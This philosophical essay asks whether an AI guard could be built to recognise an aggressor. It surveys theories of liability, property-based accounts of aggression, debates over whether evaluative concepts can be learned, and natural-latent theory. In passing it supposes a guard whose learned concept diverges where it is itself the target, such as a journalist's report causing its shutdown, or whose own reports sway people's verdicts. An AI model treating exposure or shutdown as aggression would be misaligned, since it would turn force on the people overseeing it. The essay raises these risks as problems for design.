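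Frowe also argues from the opposite direction, using a case in which the wind has blown someone down a well towards you. Surely you may step aside, though the fall will then kill her. You may also get under a shield, or keep hold of a flagpole that will impale her. Frowe asks why, then, you may not vaporize the falling person with a ray gun. McMahan replies that in every case except the ray gun you are only declining to break her fall, so you let her die, which is easier to justify than killing her.

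Otsuka and McMahan both replace Thomson's test with responsibility. Otsuka counts a person as responsible for a danger if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous. For McMahan, people are liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, through an action that lacks objective justification. This makes the driver liable, though blameless, because he chose to drive for his own purposes and knew that this carried a tiny risk to others. The pedestrian could have avoided the encounter by staying at home, but she imposed no comparable risk on anyone. McMahan grants that this difference is slight, but thinks it decides who should bear the harm because the harm cannot be divided. If it could be, he thinks, she might have to bear part of it.

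McMahan finds some support in tort law. If the falling man merely broke your leg, no form of strict liability would make him pay. But McMahan admits that the driver would not be liable for an injury either.

McMahan's critics doubt that such slight responsibility can make someone liable to be killed. McMahan describes a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb, so that his next call will kill someone. He thinks this man is not liable, because making calls is not a risky kind of activity and the man could not have foreseen the result. But a rigged phone is possible, though much less likely than a brake failure, so the difference between the caller and the driver seems to be one of degree. Seth Lazar adds that the pedestrian could also foresee that a car might one day go out of control near her, and asks why she and the driver should not toss a coin. McMahan answers that only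 the driver exposed someone else to danger. He acknowledges, however, that most of us have "only weak or doubtful intuitions" about the driver's case, and concludes that we need a theory to guide us. A machine that learned from people's verdicts would likewise get little guidance on this case.

McMahan's test also contains a moral term. He defines a harm as unjust if the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it, so to decide whether one person is liable, we first need to know whether the other is. This is easy when the victim was simply walking along the pavement, but in a long feud, a guard would have to trace the earlier injuries back to a point where it knew what each side was entitled to.

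### Treating people as if they had no rights

Jonathan Quong agrees that liability requires responsibility but denies that responsibility is enough. According to the library summary of *The morality of defensive force* (2020), he holds that we cannot understand defensive force without asking how it fits into a general account of justice and rights. His test for liability is whether a person treats someone as if she lacked a right that she in fact has.

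In one of McMahan's examples, the identical twin of an escaped murderer has car trouble at night and knocks at the nearest house to ask for a telephone. The frightened resident takes him for the murderer and attacks him. Quong holds her liable because, although her mistake is reasonable, she acts on the false assumption that the twin may be killed. The careful driver makes no such assumption about anyone, and so keeps his right not to be killed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Quong thinks that the benefits of careful driving justify the practice despite its risks, and that pedestrians therefore have no right that others refrain from it.

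Quong still allows the pedestrian to defend herself, because she has a personal prerogative to put more weight on her own life or the lives of people close to her. The driver has the same prerogative, so he may fight back. A stranger to both has no such reason to take sides. Under Quong's account, a guard with no special tie to the pedestrian would therefore have to leave the driver alone, whereas a guard following Thomson's account would blow up the car. The first guard could defend the pedestrian only if she could pass her prerogative on to it, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can do that.

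Thomson had already attacked permissions of this kind. If the fact that my life is at stake lets me kill an innocent person, she asked, why may I not eat a baby to avoid starving? The same worry arises about trampling the passer-by in the burning building. According to McMahan, Quong's reply would be that a person has a right to the space she occupies, so someone who kills her to get through uses something that is hers. The falling man has no such claim to the space where you are lying. Frowe and Otsuka have both criticized this reply, which protects the passer-by by assigning her a right to the space she occupies.

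David Clark argued in 2026 that Quong's test covers too few people, because it applies only to mistakes about who has which rights. A demolition worker who carelessly assumes that a building is empty has no false belief about anybody's rights, but if someone is inside, many people would think him liable. Quong could answer that the person inside may still defend herself under her prerogative, though this would not cover a stranger who wanted to save her. Clark also argued that the best reading of treating someone "as if" she had no rights leads back to Thomson's causal account. Christie, in *Mortal Mistakes*, objects that Quong has no good ground for treating blameworthiness as irrelevant.

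### Standing in the way

Thomson describes a case much like the burning building. A villain is shooting at you, and you can escape only across a bridge that will hold one person. A man is already on it, and if you run across, he will fall into the valley. Thomson calls the man on the bridge a bystander and says you may not cross. On her account, anyone who plays no causal part in your danger is clearly a bystander, but she leaves open whether a minimal part would matter.

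Frowe thinks Thomson is not entitled to this verdict. A person who blocks a fire exit out of malice is surely liable to force, and a person who innocently stands in the same spot has the same effect on the people inside. If someone can violate a right without fault and without acting, then either both of these people violate one or neither does. Thomson could hardly call the effect minimal, since only the person in the doorway keeps the others from getting out. She also could not easily say that malice makes the difference, because she argues in the same article that neither fault nor intention affects what a person may do. A defender of Thomson could accept the consequence and permit force against both, but would then have to give up her verdict about the bridge.

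Frowe therefore sorts people by how they affect the victim's chances. Barry (2018), in *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, illustrates her categories with a cart rolling downhill towards the victim, Vicky.

- Dirk pushes the cart. He is a direct threat, because if it hits her he will have killed her.
- Ollie is sitting on the only path by which she could get away. He is an indirect threat. He endangers her, but he will not have killed her.
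- Alice is standing on the hillside, where she makes no difference. She is a bystander.

Frowe holds that Vicky may kill a direct threat to save herself, even if he is in no way responsible, but may not kill an innocent indirect threat or a bystander. She may therefore kill the driver but not the passer-by. Barry argues that if the passer-by hears about the fire and could easily step aside but stays where he is, he becomes responsible for the danger he at first posed innocently.

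Frowe's account comes closest of these to what a programmer would want. She holds that we should establish whether someone is a threat or a bystander "independently of her moral innocence or responsibility", and only afterwards ask what we may do to them. But her definition of a bystander also requires that the person's presence not reduce the "courses of defensive action morally available to Victim". McMahan gives the example of a hiker on a shaky bridge that you need to cross. You could jump over her, but your footsteps would shake her off, so she is in your way only because it would be wrong to kill her. Frowe's definition makes her an indirect threat, along with the children who live beside a munitions factory, whom most people would call bystanders. To apply the definition, we already have to know what the victim is morally permitted to do.

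If Frowe deleted the phrase, the hiker and the children would become bystanders, and the rest of the definition would depend only on who endangers whom. Barry's objection would remain. He imagines a fifth person, Abel, who notices a button that would raise a fence in front of Vicky and does not press it. On many accounts of causation, Abel is a cause of her injuries, because they would not have happened if he had pressed it. If causes must be physically connected to their effects, Abel is not a cause, but neither is Ollie, who passes no energy to anything. Frowe answers that someone who lets a child drown violates a duty to rescue but has contributed nothing to the threat. Dalrymple likewise said that withholding a cure does not cross anyone's boundary.

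| Account | What makes someone liable | Driver with failed brakes | Passer-by in the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson | He will otherwise violate a right | Liable; anyone may kill him | A bystander; may not be killed |
| Otsuka | Responsibility for the danger | Liable, since he chose to drive | Not responsible; may not be killed |
| McMahan | Responsibility for a threat of unjust harm | Liable, though blameless | Not responsible; may not be killed |
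| Quong | Treating someone as if she lacked a right | Not liable; the pedestrian may kill him, a stranger may not | Not liable; has a right to the space |
| Frowe | Responsibility for a direct or indirect threat | A direct threat; may be killed even if not liable | An indirect threat; may not be killed |

The passer-by's column concerns killing, which is what these philosophers discuss. The person trapped in the fire only has to injure the passer-by, and a guard might justify that injury as the lesser evil because it saves a life. The passer-by would still not be an aggressor, and he would probably have a claim to compensation.

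### What the accounts have in common

All five accounts require a person who contributes causally to a harm. McMahan defends this requirement with a second version of the driver's case, in which the car veers towards another motorist instead of a pedestrian. Both drivers took the same risk with other people's lives and differ only in what their cars are about to do, but most people would say that only the one whose car is out of control is liable.

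Even here, some philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a firing squad of five in which only one rifle has live rounds and none of the soldiers knows which. If the prisoner can frighten them off by shooting any one of them, it seems strange that he may shoot only the soldier with the live rounds. Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, considers people who only appear to be attacking, such as a bluffer with an unloaded gun. He suggests that they keep the right not to be harmed but lose what usually goes with it, including the standing to complain or claim compensation. Bolinger argues that social norms about signals partly determine which defensive mistakes are reasonable, so what looks like an attack in one place may not look like one in another.

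A guard that looked only for causal contributions would find far too many, such as the rival firm's contribution to the company's bankruptcy and the journalist's to the system's shutdown. Under most of these theories, neither is liable, because nobody has a right to keep its customers or to hide an accurate report. In 2025, Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich proposed dropping the requirement that a liable person threaten somebody's rights, and asking only whether the person is acting impermissibly, all things considered. Their proposal covers some cases in which nobody in particular would be wronged, such as cruelty to animals if animals have no rights. Under it, the guard would still have to judge whether the rival's price cut was morally permissible.

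### Who owns the furniture

Thomson could take the victim's right for granted, because hardly anyone doubts that people have a right not to be crushed or run over. Rights over things are more controversial, and much of the force in ordinary life is used in disputes over things. Many libertarians make a ban on aggression their first principle. Murray Rothbard, whose *For a New Liberty* (1973) made this non-aggression principle widely known, defined aggression as starting to use or threaten violence against another's person or property. This definition would not count the victim who picks up an anti-tank gun as an aggressor, because the victim did not start the violence. But whether someone has started violence against another's property depends on who owns it, not just on who moved first.

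Rothbard himself recognizes the difficulty in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), where he imagines seeing one man seize another by the wrist and pull off his watch. An observer cannot tell from the scene which man is the criminal, because the first may be taking back a watch that the second stole from him.

The bailiff's case works the same way. Before the court's order, a stranger who carries off the debtor's furniture is the aggressor, and the debtor may bar the door. Once the order gives someone else the better claim to the furniture, a debtor who bars the door becomes the aggressor, because he is withholding what he no longer has a right to keep. If the debt is for unpaid tax, Rothbard would have called the bailiff the aggressor, since he regarded taxation as robbery.

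G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher and persistent critic of Nozick, used this dependence to object to libertarian claims about freedom. Suppose he pitches a tent in somebody's large back garden and the police drag him out. They have plainly interfered with what he was doing. A libertarian will say that they have not restricted his freedom in any sense that matters, because the garden was not his. But then "freedom" means the freedom to do what one has a right to do, and a justly convicted murderer loses no freedom when he is imprisoned. Cohen thought that libertarians switch between this meaning and freedom from interference. They condemn interference with owners as an attack on freedom, then rely on the owners' rights to explain why interference with non-owners is not.

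The argument also applies to aggression. If the word means using force first, the police commit aggression against the camper, and the principle condemns both theft and the enforcement of property. If it means using force against what someone owns, the principle forbids only the violation of property rights and cannot justify having those rights instead of others. Hale made a similar point about coercion in 1923.

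Rothbard accepted the second meaning and supplied the missing theory. He held that people own their bodies, any unowned resources they were the first to use, and anything they have since received by gift or exchange. None of these rules refers to aggression, so the definition avoids circularity in the same way as Wertheimer's account of coercion, by relying on a separate account of rights. Evidence can settle who first ploughed a field, but the answer helps identify the aggressor only for those who accept the rule of first use.

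Cohen disputed the theory in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), asking why we should assume that land began as nobody's property instead of everybody's. If it was everybody's, the first person to fence a field took something from the others without their consent, and a neighbour who pulls the fence down is resisting. Nozick had allowed people to appropriate land as long as nobody ended up worse off, which brings back the problem of the baseline. Cohen pointed out that Nozick compared the result only with leaving the land unowned, and not with other ways of sharing it. Libertarians reply that under joint ownership nobody could pick an apple without asking the whole of humanity. That is a serious reason to prefer a rule of first use, but it is a reason about what people should be entitled to. Two systems with the same non-aggression principle but different rules of first ownership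 would defend opposite sides when the neighbour takes down the fence.

A designer could try to avoid this problem by counting only force against people's bodies as "aggression", since there is much less dispute about those. Neither the bailiff nor a burglar would then be an aggressor as long as he touched nobody. But a householder who grabbed the burglar's arm to save her television would be the first to use force on a person, so the guard would have to defend the burglar against her.

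## Whether there is a pattern to learn

The definitions so far either contain a moral term or misclassify clear cases, but a machine might not need a definition. A developer could show it thousands of incidents that people have already labeled as aggression or not, then have it label new ones. That works only if the incidents people call aggression have something in common that the machine can detect. Philosophers have disagreed since the early 1980s about whether the cases an evaluative word covers share a feature of this kind.

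### An outsider learning the word

The best-known argument that they may not comes from John McDowell's 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not share its outlook. The outsider wants to master the community's word for that virtue, which means applying it correctly in new cases and noticing when he has misapplied it. Many philosophers find an argument in this passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as follows.

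1. Suppose we could separate an evaluative concept into a non-evaluative description that covers exactly the same cases and an evaluation of those cases. Then someone could master which cases the concept covers without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody can anticipate how people will use the concept, well enough to master which cases it covers, without understanding the evaluation.
3. Therefore we cannot separate the concept in this way.

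Suppose the outsider studies recordings of a thousand scuffles in which the locals have marked the aggressor. He notices that the aggressor usually moves first and hits harder. Then he sees a rugby player flatten an opponent, a bouncer drag a customer out of a bar and a nurse hold down a delirious patient. If McDowell is right, he will keep mistaking such people for aggressors until he understands what the locals objected to in the recorded scuffles.

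Even if "aggressor" does not mean the same as any non-evaluative description, some such description might still apply to all aggressors and nothing else. People used the word "water" for centuries before chemists discovered that all water is H2O. If research could find such a description of aggressors, the outsider could use it, and the second premise would be false. So the argument needs the stronger claim that the things an evaluative word applies to share no similarity that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms, whether or not that similarity is part of the word's meaning. Philosophers call this claim shapelessness.

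Margaret Little notes that someone can be cruel by kicking a dog, mocking a person who is easily hurt or forgetting somebody when sending out party invitations. Causing pain with a spinal tap is not cruel, and she thinks we cannot explain the difference without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin adds that the verdict can keep changing as we learn more details. Refusing to share chocolate with a child may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may be kinder after all if somebody has just hurt her feelings. Similarly, shoving a stranger is aggression unless he was about to step in front of a bus.

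Examples like these make shapelessness plausible but don't prove it. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that shapelessness is true for all we know, and he notes that, for all he knows, it could also be false.

Some philosophers accept that no description covers the right cases but still separate description from evaluation. Stephan Burton suggested that "selfish" means bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. Similarly, an aggressor might be someone who acts wrongly in a certain way because of some particular use of force. McDowell's argument does not refute this analysis, because the description "uses force" covers far more cases than the word "aggressor". But that breadth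 also makes the analysis no help to a programmer. The description fits the rugby player and the nurse as well as the burglar, so a program would still need the evaluation to pick out the burglar.

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, also thinks the argument fails as a general objection to such analyses. She reads McDowell's point as one about evaluation in general, not mainly about thick words. It would therefore also apply to a word like "threat" if the word's baseline is how well off someone ought to be.

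### Learning from finitely many cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith published the main reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how plain information shapes moral judgement. We learn that an action broke a promise and think it wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise saved a life and decide it was right. Later we find out that many more people died as a result and return to our first view.

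Nearly all philosophers on both sides accept that two worlds alike in every non-evaluative respect must also be alike evaluatively. A complete non-evaluative description of a world therefore settles whether a given act in it is right. López de Sa (2008) explains in *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith* that this gives us a list of truths of the form "if D₁, the act is right", where D₁, D₂ and so on are the complete descriptions under which some act is right. Nothing so far prevents the list from being a random jumble, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that it can't be, because people learn the word "right".

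1. People learn "right" from a finite number of cases.
2. They go on to apply it correctly to new ones.
3. They could not do this unless some pattern allowed them to project from the old cases to the new.
4. So there is such a pattern.

A pattern that nobody could know would be no better than none, since the cases would look random to a learner. Someone might reply that the pattern exists but only evaluative words can express it. "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" answers that this is just G. E. Moore's century-old doctrine that moral properties are in a class of their own. The argument also applies to "aggressor", because children learn what counts as starting a fight from a limited number of playground fights, and as adults they apply the lesson to wars.

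The pattern may be loose. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common except being games, and that they are related by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Suppose the first two of four games share a feature F₁, the second and third share F₂, and the last two share F₃. Then all four have the property of being F₁ or F₂ or F₃, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith count as a pattern. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, points out that such patterns can be trivial, since all four also have the property of being one of those four games. A disjunction helps a learner only if it also covers games they have not met.

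Tsu collects several objections to the third step. Jay Garfield argued that minds as limited as ours could learn only a fairly short and clear pattern, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". This objection seems weak to me, because people often follow patterns they cannot state. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can explicitly judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

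Two further objections describe how people could learn a concept without any feature that all its cases share. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people took longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which suggests that they had learned what typical birds are like. John Horty holds that we learn defaults, such as that birds fly, together with the conditions that defeat them, such as being a penguin. Tsu concludes that the ability to go on to new cases does not prove there is a common feature. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith say they mean "pattern" only in the weak sense of whatever makes it possible to go on to new cases. A prototype or a set of defaults does that, so the two accounts look more like proposals about what the pattern is than objections to there being one.

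A guard that had learned what a typical aggressor is like would recognise the jealous man with a weapon at once, but would be least reliable about the bailiff. A guard that had learned defaults, such as that whoever uses force first is the aggressor, would also need to learn the exceptions for consent, rescue, court orders and the rules of a sport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports an argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge that the list must be finite. They argue that people could not reliably judge new cases unless a limited number of considerations mattered and a limited number of conditions defeated them in regular ways. Their critics reply that this overestimates how far even wise people's judgement extends. If the critics are right, a guard trained on human verdicts would have no reliable verdicts to learn from for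 cases unlike anything people have faced.

### A pattern in the reactions

McDowell's defenders also answer that Jackson, Pettit and Smith look for the pattern in the wrong place. Tsu gives the example of a grown man in colourful costume who dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see an act of filial piety. Someone from elsewhere might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why the word "piety" applies to them. On this view, competent users of a word share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes a sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and what resembles what. Cases belong together because people with that sense respond to them in the same way.

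Jackson, Pettit and Smith anticipated this answer and called it "restricted particularism". López de Sa states it with a formula of a kind that philosophers also use for colours:

x is F if and only if x is disposed to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

For "aggressor", R might be the indignant judgement that this person started it, S the members of some community, and C being calm and well informed. The completed formula would not be evaluative. A psychologist could fill it in without being indignant at anybody, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith accept that it counts as a descriptive pattern. But the psychologist would have to find out what makes these people indignant, which is a large part of what they value. So if restricted particularism is true, we can define "aggressor" without making value judgements, but we still have to describe human values.

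Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that this view makes ordinary moral argument senseless. For example, people who oppose contraception because it is unnatural have to explain why they do not also oppose spectacles. This challenge relies on a similarity between contraception and spectacles themselves, which should be irrelevant if only our reactions unify the cases. López de Sa answers that people who argue this way presuppose that they would respond alike, and that this presupposition is enough to make such comparisons relevant. I find the answer persuasive, but it implies that comparisons will stop working between people who respond differently. A libertarian and G. A. Cohen could compare any number of tents and gardens without agreeing on who had intruded on whom, because they don't respond alike to ownership.

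The formula also leaves open how to specify S. López de Sa calls a specification rigid if it picks out people as they actually are, and flexible if it picks them out as they would be if they changed. His preferred example of a flexible account is David Lewis's, on which something is good if and only if we are disposed to value it under appropriately reflective conditions. "We" means the speaker and those relevantly like him, so if the speaker had different dispositions, "good" would pick out different things.

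### Horses and aggressors

Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness has much to do with evaluation. The idea rests on the observation that nobody can reliably extend a word like "cruel" from old cases to new ones using only non-evaluative features. He accepts this for the sake of argument and asks whether other words are any different. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define "horse" and "red" without already relying on those concepts. "Painful" is a psychological word, and nobody seems able to say what falls under it without understanding pain.

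In his most concrete example, a body part can keep its role in development even if biologists knock out a gene that normally helps to build it, because other genes take over. Terms for anatomical structures may therefore have no equivalent at the level of genes and molecules. Väyrynen concludes that the difficulty shows at most that we cannot reduce cruelty to something that doesn't involve cruelty, which would be true whether or not "cruel" is evaluative. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that brilliant philosophers have spent their lives trying to analyse knowledge, truth and probability, and no analysis has won wide acceptance.

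McDowell might welcome the comparison, since he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire in learning the rule. If every concept requires immersion in a practice, then evaluative concepts are not unusual, and Väyrynen has shown only that the thesis is very general. Väyrynen answers that such a general thesis cannot support the special conclusions about ethics that philosophers have drawn from it.

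This is somewhat encouraging for a designer, since programs recognise horses in photographs although nobody has defined a horse. But the two farmers could know every fact about their field and still disagree about who is intruding. Such disagreement is rare over whether an animal is a horse, once people know every fact about its anatomy and ancestry.

### What to expect from a trained machine

These positions lead to different predictions about a system that learns from examples. Suppose a developer trains a system on detailed descriptions of thousands of incidents, each paired with people's verdicts on who was the aggressor. The descriptions include everyone's movements, injuries, beliefs and title deeds, but no evaluative words or signs of how anyone reacted. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that the pattern lies in the acts and their circumstances, the system should learn to label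 new incidents, given enough cases. If McDowell is right, it should label incidents like the old ones correctly but make errors on new kinds. Väyrynen's argument gives no reason to expect more trouble with "aggressor" than with equally complicated words. If a system given only film footage failed, that would refute none of these positions, because Jackson, Pettit and Smith are talking about complete descriptions.

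Language models are a poor test of the disagreement. Their training text is full of accusations, excuses and court judgements, so they are more like a foreigner who has read all of a community's letters than an outsider with a stack of recordings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two reasons to think that models might learn what words mean from text alone. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text shows for "justice" just as it does for "prime number". Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may get their reference from the community whose writing trained it, much as people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it. McDowell could accept both points. A language model that identifies aggressors well may have learned either a pattern in the acts or what the writers of its training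 text resent.

It is also hard to tell which pattern a system has learned. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply to language models an argument that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. The argument is that any finite record of a word's use fits more than one rule for applying it to new cases. A standard illustration is the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined up to today if they look green and to things examined later if they look blue. Every green thing examined so far fits both "green" and "grue". A system's concept of an aggressor might likewise match the human one in every recorded case and differ in the first case where the supposed victim is the system itself, as with the journalist. Barman and colleagues conclude that good scores on a fixed set of cases do not establish that a model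 has the concept, and they propose testing whether it preserves rules and concepts when the domain grows.

Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to machines. Yet people apply words to new cases in roughly the same way, which McDowell would attribute to their shared form of life. A machine that learned from their words may or may not have picked up the same inclinations, and the training cases are not enough to determine whether it has.

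A model that has learned one ordinary use of a word may still hide that people use it in other ways. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses words that look purely descriptive but contain a value judgement, such as "obesity". A manager who asks a model for the most qualified candidate may receive one name, with no sign that "qualified" had several reasonable readings. Similarly, a guard could report that it has identified the aggressor, and its owner would not learn that half the town would have named the other party.

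### Two conditions on a shared variable

Wentworth and Lorell start from an observation similar to that of Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Their theory of natural latents gives a precise account of one way the world could supply such meanings in advance. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly.

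The theory concerns two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and two conditions that a latent may satisfy.

- **Mediation.** A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). In other words, Λ accounts for everything that either part tells us about the other.
- **Redundancy.** A latent Λ′ is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if each of them alone is enough to determine it, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In terms of entropy, which measures remaining uncertainty in bits, H(Λ′ | X₁) = H(Λ′ | X₂) = 0.

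A natural latent satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Take two well-separated chunks of the gas, and let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of their molecules. Measuring either chunk gives very nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other, so temperature also mediates. The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it, but it may not mediate, because the patches may share a good deal besides colour.

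Their first theorem connects the two conditions.

**Theorem 1.** If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both are equal to Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has a single value. So once we know Λ, we know Λ′.

The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, but the majority result is only roughly redundant, because a nearly fair coin may give mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the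 first. Theorem 1 then guarantees that the bias leaves at most about twice that much uncertainty about the majority, or 0.12 bits.

The translatability theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but their models may otherwise differ completely.

**Theorem 2.** Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever mediating latent Bob uses if and only if her latent is also redundant over X₁ and X₂.

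The "if" half follows from Theorem 1, since Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" half, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant. An alien physicist with strange concepts would therefore still have temperature somewhere in its model of the gas, provided the model explained everything the two chunks have in common.

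### Two films of a brawl

Suppose Ann and Ben are fighting in a house where one of them lives and the other has broken in. Two cameras film the fight from opposite corners, but neither film shows the break-in. We will count the intruder as the aggressor no matter who struck first, as most people would if a householder grabbed a burglar. For simplicity, assume that the films have only the order of the blows in common, and that, judging from the films alone, Ann and Ben are equally likely to be the intruder.

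| What Alice's latent records | Does it mediate between the films? | Bits unknown after watching either film | Natural latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who struck first | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Who was trespassing | No | 1 | No |
| Both | Yes | 1 | No |

Either film shows who struck the first blow, but who the aggressor was depends on the trespass. One film leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the trespass, and watching the other as well does not reduce it, so the aggressor's identity fails the redundancy condition. Suppose Alice's model records both facts and Bob's records only the first blow. The two models predict the films equally well, but Alice could not recover who the aggressor was from Bob's model.

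Real films also share the light, the furniture and the colour of Ben's shirt, so who struck first would not mediate between them on its own, but it would still be redundant. By Theorem 1, any model that accounts for everything the films share must therefore determine who struck first, and a designer could reasonably expect a capable learner to have that information somewhere. The same might be true of whose skin was cut, if boundaries are as natural as Critch believes.

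The result looks better for "aggressor" if intruders tend to strike first. If they do so in nine fights out of ten, and Ann and Ben are equally likely to be the intruder, either film leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. At ninety-nine out of a hundred, it leaves 0.08 bits, not much more than Carol's coins do, and a designer might accept the label as approximately redundant. But Carol's uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, where little depends on the answer. A guard that treated whoever struck first as the aggressor would attack the householder in one fight out of a hundred.

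A looser version of redundancy does not change the conclusion. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching data for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The two films and Alice's record of both facts pass this test, but only because the trespass is statistically independent of the films. As the title indicates, whenever a latent of this looser kind exists, so does one that the observations determine, which here is the first blow alone. The exact case, which covers this example, is easy to prove. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew a proof for the approximate case in 2025 because of a fatal flaw, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

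The designer could add the land register to what the cameras record. Each observation would then consist of a film and a copy of the register, the aggressor could be identified from either one, and the label would be redundant again. But the theorems take the observations as given, so somebody still has to choose the register.

### Two newspapers

Now let X₁ and X₂ be two newspapers' reports of the brawl. Both call Ben the aggressor. Anyone can read that label from either report alone, so it is redundant, and by Theorem 1 any model that accounts for everything the two reports have in common must determine it. This supports the hope that a system trained on human writing will learn something corresponding to the word "aggressor".

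But the variable it learns is a fact about what people said. Both reporters may have examined the evidence and the property deeds, or they may have copied the same police statement, in which case the shared variable is the opinion of the police. We might not be able to tell which from the reports alone. The label also stays redundant only as long as the reports agree. If they blame different people in one brawl out of ten, and each person is equally likely to be blamed, either report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other's verdict. Most of the disagreement will probably occur where the parties dispute who owns what, as with the neighbour who pulls down a fence.

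Philosophers looked for a pattern in two places, the acts themselves and people's responses to them, and the two examples correspond to these. The films contain only the acts, and the label is missing there. The newspapers also contain the responses, and there the label can be a natural latent as long as people respond alike. This fits restricted particularism, although two films are much less than the complete description of the world that Jackson, Pettit and Smith had in mind.

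### Conditions on the guarantee

The theorems assume that both agents make the same predictions about the chosen observations and agree on how to divide them into parts. Their predictions about other things may differ, and one agent may have learned from sources the other lacks. Each agent's latent must also mediate between X₁ and X₂, leaving none of the connection between them unexplained. A guard that follows only the audio of a fight does not satisfy the conditions for the films.

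Even so, a natural latent need not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ become independent once we know some quantity that each of them determines, and many pairs of observations have no such quantity. Where a natural latent does exist, Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that efficient learners will tend to use it, because it is the smallest variable that mediates and the largest that is redundant. Experiments on whether separately trained neural networks learn similar representations bear more directly on this claim.

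The theorems also don't establish which latent a word refers to. Wentworth and Lorell leave that to the agents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably require more complicated structures, built from several latents. "Aggressor" is unlikely to be simpler than "tree".

The same essay argues that an AI meant to pursue human goals must connect its own goals to the concepts people use. Keeping track of "quoted human concepts" is not enough, since an anthropologist can know exactly what a community calls lewd and never act on it. A defence exception could make the connection explicitly, by permitting force against whomever people would call the aggressor. The designer would then face López de Sa's choice, here between a rigid and a flexible rule. A flexible rule would follow people's verdicts as they change, even if propaganda or the guard's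 own reports caused the change. A rigid rule would keep to the verdicts people give today, so the guard would go on enforcing today's mistakes after everyone else had corrected them.

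## Defining an attack as a crossed boundary

Under Critch's programme, a machine might detect an attack without knowing what anyone thinks of it, if it could measure how much influence reaches a person by routes other than her senses.

### Critch's construction

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) starts with the complete state of the world at each moment and assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. He divides the state into four parts to pick out a living system.

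- V, the viscera, is the system's interior.
- A, the active boundary, consists of the features of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as a person's hands and voice.
- P, the passive boundary, consists of the features that the surroundings mainly control, such as the light on her retinas.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

In an ideal system, outside influence arrives only through P and inside influence leaves only through A. Real systems leak, so Critch measures the leak. He calls the inward part infiltration:

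Infil = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ ).

I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that someone who already knows Z learns about X from Y. Here Z is everything about the system now, including its perceptions, Y is its surroundings, and X is what its interior and actions will be one step later. Infiltration is how much better we can predict the system if we know its surroundings as well as its complete current state. "Agg" combines the time steps into one number, for example by taking their average or maximum. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures what escapes from the interior other than through actions, as when a scanner reads someone's thoughts.

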